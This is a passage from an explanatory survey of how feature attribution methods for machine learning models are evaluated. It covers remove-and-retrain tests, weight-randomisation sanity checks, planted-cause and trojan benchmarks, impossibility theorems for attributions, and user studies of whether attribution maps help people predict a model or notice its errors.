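Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by an attribution method, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains new networks on the altered images. A more accurate attribution should lower the new networks' accuracy more. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs. This required 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

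The baselines were a random ranking and an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Neither depends on the network, so any useful explanation ought to beat both. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU) all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad did worse than random too, while VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better.

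Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the test is then run on a different model. Suppose a bank's model uses only payslips and savings, and every salary on record matches the payslips. If we delete the payslips from all the records and retrain, the new model can use the salaries and be just as accurate. The test would make payslips look unimportant, although the original model relied on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing larger and larger shares of the variables, since accuracy should drop once all copies of the information are gone.

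An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR raises a related difficulty. Only four of its 16 variables carry information about the label. They ranked the 12 uninformative variables first, which is the worst possible order, and removed variables in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that retraining gives the right result.

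The formula for the data suggests another reading. All 16 variables share a noise term that is much larger than the signal. A linear model fitted to them will use the 12 uninformative variables to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. Deleting those 12 ruins the subtraction, so the test without retraining correctly showed that the original model relied on them. ROAR correctly identified which variables a new model would need to predict the label.

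*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an even simpler example of this difference. The label is the first of two coin flips, and one attribution selects whichever flip is important to the model. Another attribution always selects the first flip. It gets a better ROAR score than the first attribution, even though it is the same for every model and so contains no information about any of them.

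### The shape of the removed region

Another problem with retraining is what Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call class information leakage. Suppose a network decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and the test paints over it. The retrained network can still infer the side from the position of the painted area. Its accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

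Rong and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the shapes of the removed regions. For one attribution method, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

The same paper compares two versions of the test, one that removes the most important pixels first and one that removes the least important first. If both measured the quality of an attribution, they should rank the methods similarly, but across eight methods the rank correlation between them was −0.01. For example, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad averaging was the best of four related methods in one version and the worst in the other.

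Rong and colleagues make the removed region hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing pixels together. The correlation between the two versions of the test rose to 0.61. Pictures filled in this way are also more like the images the original network was trained on, so testing with and without retraining gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to test one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds, and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias".

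ROAD is a clear improvement, but both tests respond to how blurry a map is. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues took finished attribution maps and blurred them slightly. This cannot add any information about the network, because the blurring uses only the map. It nevertheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. (The comparisons cover nine kinds of map, three datasets and three levels of removal, so they are not independent of one another.)

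Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, which probably explains the result. Removing the pixels that a speckled map ranks highest leaves their neighbours in place, whereas doing the same with a blurry map removes whole regions. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each picture at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% after removing scattered pixels and 28% after removing a single rectangle, though neither choice of pixels depended on the network.

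Blurring a map can bring out information that was hidden by noise, so a blurred map isn't necessarily a worse explanation. But a better score alone doesn't show that a map contains more information about the model. This weakens the case for VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, the two winners of the original ROAR experiment. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the losing methods removed pixels spread over the image.

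### Preparing the model for masked inputs

A compromise is to retrain once, without using any attribution. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) continues training a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. The copy learns to handle missing parts, and because they are chosen at random, their shapes carry no information about the label. The same copy is then used to test every attribution method.

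During the test, researchers remove a random selection of the variables that the attribution ranks highly and record how often the decision changes in a copy of the model that was trained with variables missing. They never remove a larger share of the input than was removed in training, so if training removed at most 10% of the pixels, the test also removes at most 10%. They repeat the procedure with the variables that the attribution ranks as unimportant.

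Zheng and colleagues also tested F-Fidelity itself. They made a series of progressively worse versions of an attribution method by adding more and more random error, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. The older deletion test sometimes scored random attributions higher than ones that matched the known explanation.

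This is better evidence than most evaluations of this kind provide. However, detecting added noise is probably easier than choosing between two sensible methods that make different kinds of mistakes. The test also concerns a copy of the model, and someone contesting a bank's decision would want to know that the copy treats her application the same way as the original.

### Deletion tests on a language model

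Deletion and insertion work the same way for text, with words or phrases as the variables. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets a user divide a prompt into parts, estimates Shapley values for them and draws both curves. A language model returns text instead of a score, so the tool runs each masked prompt ten times and uses the share of answers that meet a condition, such as containing "no", as the score. This score is rather coarse, because with ten answers it can easily be off by 0.15.

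In a worked example, GPT-4o mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who does not eat raw meat, and it correctly answered no. When whole sentences were the variables, the two sentences containing these facts got the highest attributions, and the explanation's fidelity score, based on the area of the curves, was 0.77. Separating phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest of their sentences raised the score to 0.96.

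The higher score shows that the second explanation located the important words more precisely. It does not show that the model reasoned correctly, although Boyle and colleagues say the user had confirmed this. A model that answered no whenever a prompt contained both "tartare" and "raw meat" could produce the same curves, and it would also answer no for a customer who loves raw meat. Changing the customer's taste in the prompt would distinguish this shortcut from correct reasoning better than any deletion curve would.

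### Randomizing the weights

Another kind of test changes the model and keeps the input the same. If an attribution explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attributions before and after randomizing the weights, either cumulatively from the output layer back towards the input or one layer at a time. They also compared attributions from properly trained networks with those from networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize.

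When the weights became random, the gradient changed substantially, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradient at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation hardly changed. Its maps look crisp and convincing, but they resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions.

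The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still looked similar to the originals after layers were randomized, and they ranked pixels similarly by the absolute size of their attributions. But when the ranking included the attributions' signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose 80% of an image is black, as in a typical picture of a handwritten digit, and the baseline is also black, so Integrated Gradients gives those pixels an attribution of 0 for any network. Suppose also that two networks have nothing in common, and their attributions for the remaining 20% are unrelated in size and sign. The rank correlation of the sizes is still 0.98, because both maps have zeros in the same places, but with signs included the correlation is 0. The maps look similar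 because of the picture and the baseline, so their similarity doesn't show that Integrated Gradients ignores the network. For the same reason, an outline of the digit in the map is no evidence that the network has learned anything about digits.

### Whether randomization tests mislead

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images influenced the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network responds to it and a trained network uses it to decide. The correct map may therefore look much the same for both networks, and a method that produces similar maps for them has not necessarily failed.

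To separate the two cases, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image from a random one. In the simplest task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks on these tasks. The evidence is a set of example maps, so it depends on the visual inspection that Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Still, a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.

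Even so, if guided backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs hardly change when the weights are randomized, a user cannot rely on them to detect a fault in the weights, whatever the reason for the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful explanation has to depend on the model, but they argue that this requirement is weak. A method that turned the weights into random noise would pass every randomization test while producing useless maps.

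*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the version of the test that starts with the output layer. One reason for caution is that when only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same edges and textures, and the output still depends on them. Even a correct attribution might then keep part of its old pattern, so the amount of change does not directly measure how good a method is.

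### Planting a known cause

Researchers come closest to knowing the correct attribution when they build a model whose decisions have a known cause. They alter the training data so that, for example, a watermark determines the label, fit a model to the data, and check that adding or removing the watermark changes the decision. They then test whether the attribution assigns high importance to the watermark.

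Some of the tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed are of this kind. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, which is possible only if each network uses the right object. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In a harder task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both methods again highlighted the correct half in the examples. However, this network was right only 77% of the time, so it is less certain that it used the correct half of any single picture.

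A trojan is planted in a network so that a small pattern, the trigger, makes the network give a particular answer regardless of what else is in the picture. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used trojans to test 16 attribution methods from Captum, a software library. For each picture with a trigger, they compared the attribution map with an ideal map, equal to 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and measured the average difference per pixel. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but only one, a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, consistently did better than a blank map of zeros.

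The measure behind this result is harsh when the trigger is small. Suppose a trigger covers 2% of the picture. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and right on all the others, so its average error is 0.02. A map that gives the trigger a value of 1 and every other pixel 0.05 has an average error of 0.049, more than twice as much. Yet anyone would spot the trigger at once on the second map and could not find it on the blank one. Beating the blank map is still easy, since a map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and left the rest blank would do so. A ranking measure, such as the share of the top 2% of pixels that lie on the trigger, would come closer to what a user needs.

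The scoring rule can also determine the result when variables are correlated. If salaries always match payslips, for example, conditional sampling credits the salary even when the bank's formula does not use it. A planted-cause test would count this as an error, although the method is working as designed.

Planted causes also tend to be easier to find than real ones. A watermark sits in one place and has a strong effect, and the researcher knows where to look. An auditor of an unfamiliar model does not know whether there is a watermark, and has to notice something suspicious in maps that also highlight many legitimate features. If the real cause is spread thinly over thousands of variables, there may be no region for a map to highlight. All of these tests depend on the model's owner being honest, since someone who controls a model can make its explanations misleading.

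Yona and Greenfeld suggest using artificial tasks to choose a method for a particular job, rather than seeking one method that is best everywhere. Suppose a hospital worries that its model relies on marks left by different scanners. It could add a faint artificial mark to some of its own scans, fit a second model that depends on that mark, and show the second model's attribution maps to a radiologist who doesn't know about the mark. If she doesn't notice the mark in those maps, clean-looking maps from the real model are weak evidence that it doesn't use the scanner marks.

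## What can an exact attribution still not tell us?

An exact attribution can still mislead, because people use it to answer questions about inputs other than the one it explains. An applicant refused a loan wants to know whether more savings would help, and an auditor whether erasing a watermark from an X-ray would change the diagnosis. SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the difference between the input's score and the baseline's among the input variables, and that difference may reveal very little about the effect of such changes.

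### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user picks a variable and a range around its current value, and tries to decide which of two kinds of model she has. For recourse, a change that a person can make to get a better decision, she asks whether the model's score is higher, on average, above the variable's current value than below it. For the watermark, she asks whether the score stays constant over the range or changes by at least some amount ε.

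One of the two kinds of model is the null hypothesis and the other is the alternative. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it, such as "if the number is positive, the score rises". *Specificity* is the probability that the rule accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all models of the relevant kind, so a good rule has to work for every model. A perfect rule has a specificity and sensitivity of 1. For any rule that ignores the attribution, the two add up to 1. For example, a coin flip has 0.5 for both, and a rule that always accepts the null hypothesis has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

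"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, no rule that uses its output to infer the model's behavior can have worst-case sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. Random guessing already reaches 1, so SHAP with independent sampling and Integrated Gradients, which are both complete and linear, do not improve on guessing in the worst case.

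The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the variable can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline has some weight outside the range the user asks about. A black image used as the baseline usually meets the second part of this condition. Second, the possible models include those that behave near the input in the way the user wants to test and are piecewise linear further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

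### Changing the model away from the input

The proof keeps the model as it is near the input and changes it elsewhere. Suppose three banks score applicants on savings alone, with a baseline of 0. An applicant with savings of 0.8 wants to know what her score would be if her savings were anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives each bank's scores at certain savings levels, and the scores vary linearly between those levels.

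| Bank | Savings 0 | Savings 0.7 | Savings 0.8 | Savings 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Any complete method gives her savings an attribution of 0.8 at all three banks, because savings is the only variable and the score rises by 0.8 from the baseline. But saving a little more would raise her score at bank A, leave it unchanged at bank B and lower it at bank C. She could not tell the banks apart by her score either, since it is 0.8 at all three.

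Her attribution can also change when the scores near her stay the same. If bank A gave a score of 2 to people without savings, with a straight line from there to 0.7, her attribution would change from 0.8 to −1.2.

For models with several variables, the proof adds up one-variable functions like these. Linearity gives each variable the attribution of its own function, and completeness determines the value of that attribution. If the baseline is a distribution, the slope outside the range is chosen to give the required average score. These models have no interactions, so this problem is separate from the one with the two banks, whose different formulas gave identical attributions.

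As an example of the risk, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trials study by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem may not strictly cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, and the proof requires variables with more than a few values. The inference is still unsafe, because the effects of yes-or-no variables can cancel in a Shapley value, as they did for "never" and "fails".

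### An attribution with the wrong sign

Similar failures occur in models far simpler than the theorem requires. Consider f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline equally likely to be −0.866 or 0.866. The score at x = 1 is 0. The two baseline scores are about 1.616 and −0.116, which average 0.75, so any complete method gives x an attribution of −0.75. But the slope at x = 1 is 2·1 − 1 = +1. A reader who saw the negative attribution and lowered x to 0.9 to raise the score would instead reduce it to −0.09, while raising x to 1.1 would increase it to 0.11.

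The attribution is correct, since the score at x = 1 is 0.75 below the baseline's average. But it doesn't show which way the score changes as x moves away from 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues examine how often this happens in the family a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and the baseline above, the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in 31% of draws. The paper proves that the signs disagree in more than 25% of draws whenever the baseline's average xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1.

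The proof also assumes that the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from the statement. If the baseline is always 0.866, the signs disagree in only about 1% of draws. A nearby baseline makes the attribution behave more like a slope.

### What happened with trained networks

The theorem covers all sufficiently rich models, including many that no training procedure would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attributions on networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network.

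To find the right answers, they moved one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the scores. For recourse, they checked whether the average score was higher above the variable's current value or below it. For spurious variables, they checked whether the score varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. The rules compared the attribution, or its absolute value, with each of 40 thresholds.

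SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing, but only on some of the tables. On images, where each variable was a single pixel, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables may be simple enough for local slopes to remain valid over the range they tested.

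The rule for recourse puts the attributions at a disadvantage, because it can fail even for a linear model. In the first section, an applicant's below-average income got an attribution of −0.5, although more income would have raised her score. Dividing −0.5 by her distance from the average, −5 thousand pounds, gives the correct weight of 0.1 per thousand. The experiments used the attribution without this division.

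This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline was each variable's average rather than its minimum. Almost no value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution would nearly always have the same sign as the weight. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence that no better reading exists for trained networks.

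The gradient does better on such questions because it is correct about tiny changes, but it doesn't show how small a change has to be for this to hold. For example, K·(x − 1)² has a gradient of 0 at x = 1 for every K, but increasing x by 0.1 raises the score by 0.01 if K is 1 and by 10 if K is 1,000.

### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can query the model can change the input and look at the new score. For the refused applicant at (0, 0, 1), one query with full salary and payslips shows that she would then get the loan. One query with the salary removed also distinguishes the two banks that have identical attributions.

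It takes more queries to rule out an effect anywhere in a range. Bilodeau and colleagues propose drawing random values from the range and concluding that the variable matters if any of them changes the score. This test gives no false alarms. To limit the chance of missing an effect, one has to assume that the score changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. If the effect reaches ε somewhere in a range of width δ, they calculate that n queries detect it with a probability of at least

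1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

For p variables that change together, the fraction 2ε/(L·δ) is raised to the power p, because a random query has to land close enough to the effect in every variable at once. The table shows how many queries give a 90% chance of detection when L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which makes the fraction 0.4.

| Variables in the group | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
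| 20 | 210 million |
| 100 | about 10⁴⁰ |

The paper gives a figure of roughly 20,000 queries for a ten-pixel watermark, but the formula is correct only if the effect peaks well inside the range. If it peaks in a corner, the fraction is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and ten variables need about 22 million queries. The user must also know L. With L = 10, even a single variable needs 57 queries.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially however we choose them, even if each query also returns the gradient. The reason is the same as for the narrow spike in the second section, which could be in any of a huge number of boxes.

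Many users don't need a guarantee against every possible hidden effect, so they can make fewer queries to the model. For example, a classifier that relies on a watermark is unlikely to respond only to one narrow combination of pixel values. Replacing the whole watermark with its surroundings takes one query and would probably reveal the effect, but an unchanged score would not prove that the watermark never matters.

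### Recourse and robustness

An applicant who wants recourse needs an explanation that points to a change they can make. They may also want it to be robust, so that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method that returns a single attribution for each input can guarantee both properties for every model.

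One variable is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a bank offers loans of up to £10,000 and loans of at least £30,000, but refuses any amount in between. An applicant can change the amount she asks for by at most £10,000. If she asks for £19,000, she can get a loan only by asking for less, so the attribution should be negative. If she asks for £21,000, she can get one only by asking for more, so it should be positive.

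A robust attribution changes gradually between these two amounts, so it must be zero somewhere between them. An applicant at that point gets no advice, even though she could qualify for at least one of the two kinds of loan. If the attribution jumps from negative to positive, everyone gets useful advice, but two applicants whose amounts differ by a pound may get opposite explanations.

Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their result also covers counterfactual explanations, which one can treat as attributions that list the change to make in each variable. Instability is not always a defect, because sometimes the best advice does switch between two similar people.

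The conflict arises around the inputs where the advice has to switch, so an applicant who asks for £12,000 can still get a clear answer. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, applies at any input. Fokkema and colleagues discuss returning several attributions as one remedy. The applicant at £20,000 would then learn that she can ask for either more or less. Wachter and colleagues' recommendation to offer several counterfactuals has the same effect.

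### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues study whether a person who receives an explanation learns anything new about the model. They start with all the functions that she considers possible and keep only those that give her input the score she received. They call an explanation *informative* if it makes the remaining set less complex.

Their complexity measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well a set of functions can fit random labels. One draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and finds the function in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is how well that function matches them, averaged over many draws. A set with only one function has complexity 0.

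A recipient who knows that the model is linear can work it out completely from its gradient and one score. If she knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient is not informative, because the model can have that gradient at her input and bend in any direction right next to it. Knowing that the model is almost linear is not enough either. The function x + 0.001·sin(10,000·x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

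SHAP uses scores from a much larger part of the input space but is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. With independent sampling, SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for inputs that share at least one value with the explained input. A deep tree can have the required scores on those inputs and still fit any labels at the random test points. If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative for a large enough n.

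Some explanations are informative even for very complex models because they apply to a whole region of inputs. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that no smaller change would switch the decision, although practical software usually returns some nearby input with the other decision, which carries no such guarantee. A perfect *anchor* is a rule, such as "employed and has payslips", that guarantees the same decision for practically everyone who satisfies it. A gradient can also be informative if the model's slopes have a known limit and the developer certifies how slowly the gradient changes within a stated distance.

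Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such additions or a guarantee that the model is simple, people learn nothing tangible about the model from local explanations. They find it hard to imagine that current methods are suitable for audits or for the European Union's AI Act.

This conclusion depends heavily on the strict definition of an informative explanation. Suppose a model is a sum of one-variable functions, each of them a deep tree. SHAP then gives the exact difference between each function's value and its average, but the definition still classes this as uninformative. The statement that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 also counts as uninformative, because a random test input almost never matches that application exactly, even though the statement may tell the applicant just what she needed to know.

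An anchor that holds for 99% of the people it covers also counts as uninformative for deep trees, because the definition allows the best-fitting function to be chosen after the test inputs are drawn, so the 1% of exceptions can fall exactly on those inputs. But a bank fits its model before the next applicant arrives. If she resembles the people on whom the 99% was measured, she has good reason to rely on the rule.

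Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation is only meant to explain one decision. They reply that all practical methods also examine the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily restricts what the model can do there. This justifies studying what explanations reveal about the rest of the model, but it does not show that they are useless to someone who only wants to understand her own score.

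The title of Günther and colleagues' paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, also overstates their results, because perfect anchors are informative for trees of any depth. Under their definition, an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity by any amount. They say the next step is to measure how much information an explanation gives.

### Equally good models with different explanations

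Training can produce different models from the same data. In the earlier example, the payslips always match the declared salary, so the formulas x1 + x3 and x2 + x3 agree on every applicant on record. Their attributions still differ. With a baseline of zero, the salary gets credit under the first formula and the payslips get none, while the reverse is true under the second. Which formula the bank gets may depend on the random numbers used in training.

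Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, an unreviewed preprint, turn this into a theorem about rankings of variables by their average importance. They want a ranking to be faithful, meaning that it agrees with each model's attributions, and stable, meaning that it is the same for every model the training could produce. They also want it to be complete, by which they mean that it puts every pair of variables in order. (This has nothing to do with attributions that sum to a score difference.)

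No ranking can have all three properties if equally good models rank the variables differently. If salary ranks above payslips in one model and below them in another, either fixed order contradicts one of the models, and the proof relies only on this conflict.

Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy, DASH, retrains the model many times and averages the absolute SHAP values. To rank two variables, they recommend at least 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference in importance between the variables and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Δ is half of σ, a single model puts the pair in the wrong order about 31% of the time, and averaging over 11 models reduces this to 5%. If Δ is 0, no number of models gives a reliable order, so the variables should be reported as tied.

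The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it is useful to a scientist who wants to know which variables predict an outcome. But if the model that refused an applicant happened to use her declared salary, she might not learn this from an average over 25 other models.

The preprint's wider claims warrant caution. It says that ranking correlated variables amounts to a coin flip, but its argument requires the two variables to be interchangeable. Its example, income and debt-to-income ratio, doesn't obviously meet that condition. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, its basic formula predicts that the favoured variable will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other, but its measurements give 1.3 to 2.5 times as many, depending on tree depth.

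Caraker and colleagues also misstate the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, claiming that it proves completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns what users can infer from such methods. Caraker and colleagues checked their own proofs by computer, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Their central theorem is still reliable because it assumes only that equally good models rank some pair of variables differently. This assumption is plausible because, as described earlier, the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group.

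### Which models occur, and what users know

One reply to these theorems is that training may never produce the models they rely on. Bilodeau and colleagues also use a harsh measure, under which a fixed rule that fails for one model of each kind has a specificity and sensitivity of 0, even if it works for a million others. They accept that training might add structure that their theory ignores. The success of the gradient and LIME on some tables suggests that training sometimes does this.

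The models in the proof are fairly ordinary, though. Bank C's score needs only one bend between the baseline and the applicant, and trained ReLU networks have bends very close to almost every input. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't remove the problem either. Users therefore have reason to measure how often a rule works for their own model before they rely on it. With query access, they can do this by changing a sample of inputs according to their attributions and checking whether the score changes as expected.

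Another reply is that users often have information beyond the attribution. In the family a·x² − x, someone who knows the formula, the input and the baseline can solve a/4 − 1 = −0.75 to get a = 1, and from that the correct slope of +1, even though the attribution is negative. Günther and colleagues allow for this kind of knowledge in their definition, so the same explanation can be informative for a linear model and uninformative for a network.

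Users rarely know a large network's formula except for one number, but a developer can sometimes guarantee a simpler property. For example, a bank could build its model so that the score never falls when savings rise. The applicant with savings of 0.8 could then rule out bank C. She still could not tell bank A, where more savings would help, from bank B, where they would make no difference, without querying the model with savings of 0.9.

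## Do attributions help people understand a model?

The theorems in the previous section limit what anyone can infer from a single attribution when many different models are possible. Someone who sees many attributions of one model might still learn how it tends to behave. Researchers can test this with experiments if they define "understanding" as something measurable.

One measure of understanding is whether a person can predict the model's output on a new input. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, take this idea from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who called the ability to run a model in one's head simulatability. They consider it a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding", but a minimum requirement for any richer one. Simulatability can be partial, as when someone knows how savings affect a score but not how the other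 variables do. Other measures are whether a person can tell the model's correct decisions from its mistakes, and whether she can name a change that would alter a decision.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who knows the loan function x1·x2 + x3 can predict every decision and say what would change it, but can't tell from the function alone which approved applicants will fail to repay. A radiologist may spot a wrong diagnosis by reading the X-ray herself, without knowing how the model went wrong.

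People's own sense of how well they understand a model is a poor substitute for these tests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians. In one of them, 27 ophthalmologists saw six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they had understood them. Boyle and colleagues asked ten people to rate their tool for explaining language models on a scale from 1 to 7. For helping them understand the model, the four novices gave it 6.3 and the six participants with machine learning experience gave it 5.8, although the novices gave it only 3.0 for ease of use. The study did not test whether the participants could predict the model's next answer.

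### Predicting the model's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied 15 images in three batches of five. Each image came with the model's answer and, for most groups, an attribution map. After each batch, they predicted the model's answers for seven new images. They did not see maps for the new images, because a map can reveal the answer without helping them understand the model.

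One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image, computed without the model, to control for the possibility that any map makes people pay closer attention. After exclusions, each task had about 240 participants, or 30 per group.

The first task used a network that told wolves from huskies by the background. It got half of the images wrong, so knowing what a wolf looks like did not help. In the second task, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. The table shows each group's accuracy over the three tests divided by that of the group without maps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped.

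| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map computed without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the best result, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of the model's answers after the last batch of wolves and huskies, against 63% for people who had seen no maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly on this task. On the leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. The group a participant was in accounted for 8.9% of the variation in scores on the wolves and huskies and 4.2% on the leaves, which Colin and colleagues class as a medium and a small effect. On the foxes, no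 method made a significant difference.

Colin and colleagues found that the maps' scores on the deletion test did not predict which ones would help people. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had among the best deletion scores. The complexity of the maps did not explain the failure on the foxes either. They favor the explanation that a map shows which parts of an image influence the model but not which properties of those parts matter. For example, a map may highlight an animal's ears without showing whether their width or their pointed shape affected the decision. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

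That correlation is based on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. On the last set of foxes, people without maps predicted only 59% of the network's answers, so those answers may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples, even with a better explanation.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether people could tell when an image classifier was wrong. Its 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. Others saw a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using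 the classifier. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

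On the ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM raised people's average accuracy by only 0.02 standard deviations, while the similar images raised it by about half a standard deviation. On the dog photographs, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images each significantly reduced people's accuracy.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, half of which Nguyen and colleagues had altered imperceptibly to fool it. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have been right about 67% of the time, and no group judging dogs did that well. On the altered dogs, heatmaps and similar images tended to make people accept the wrong label. A heatmap often highlighted the dog's body in general, which doesn't help someone who cannot tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter.

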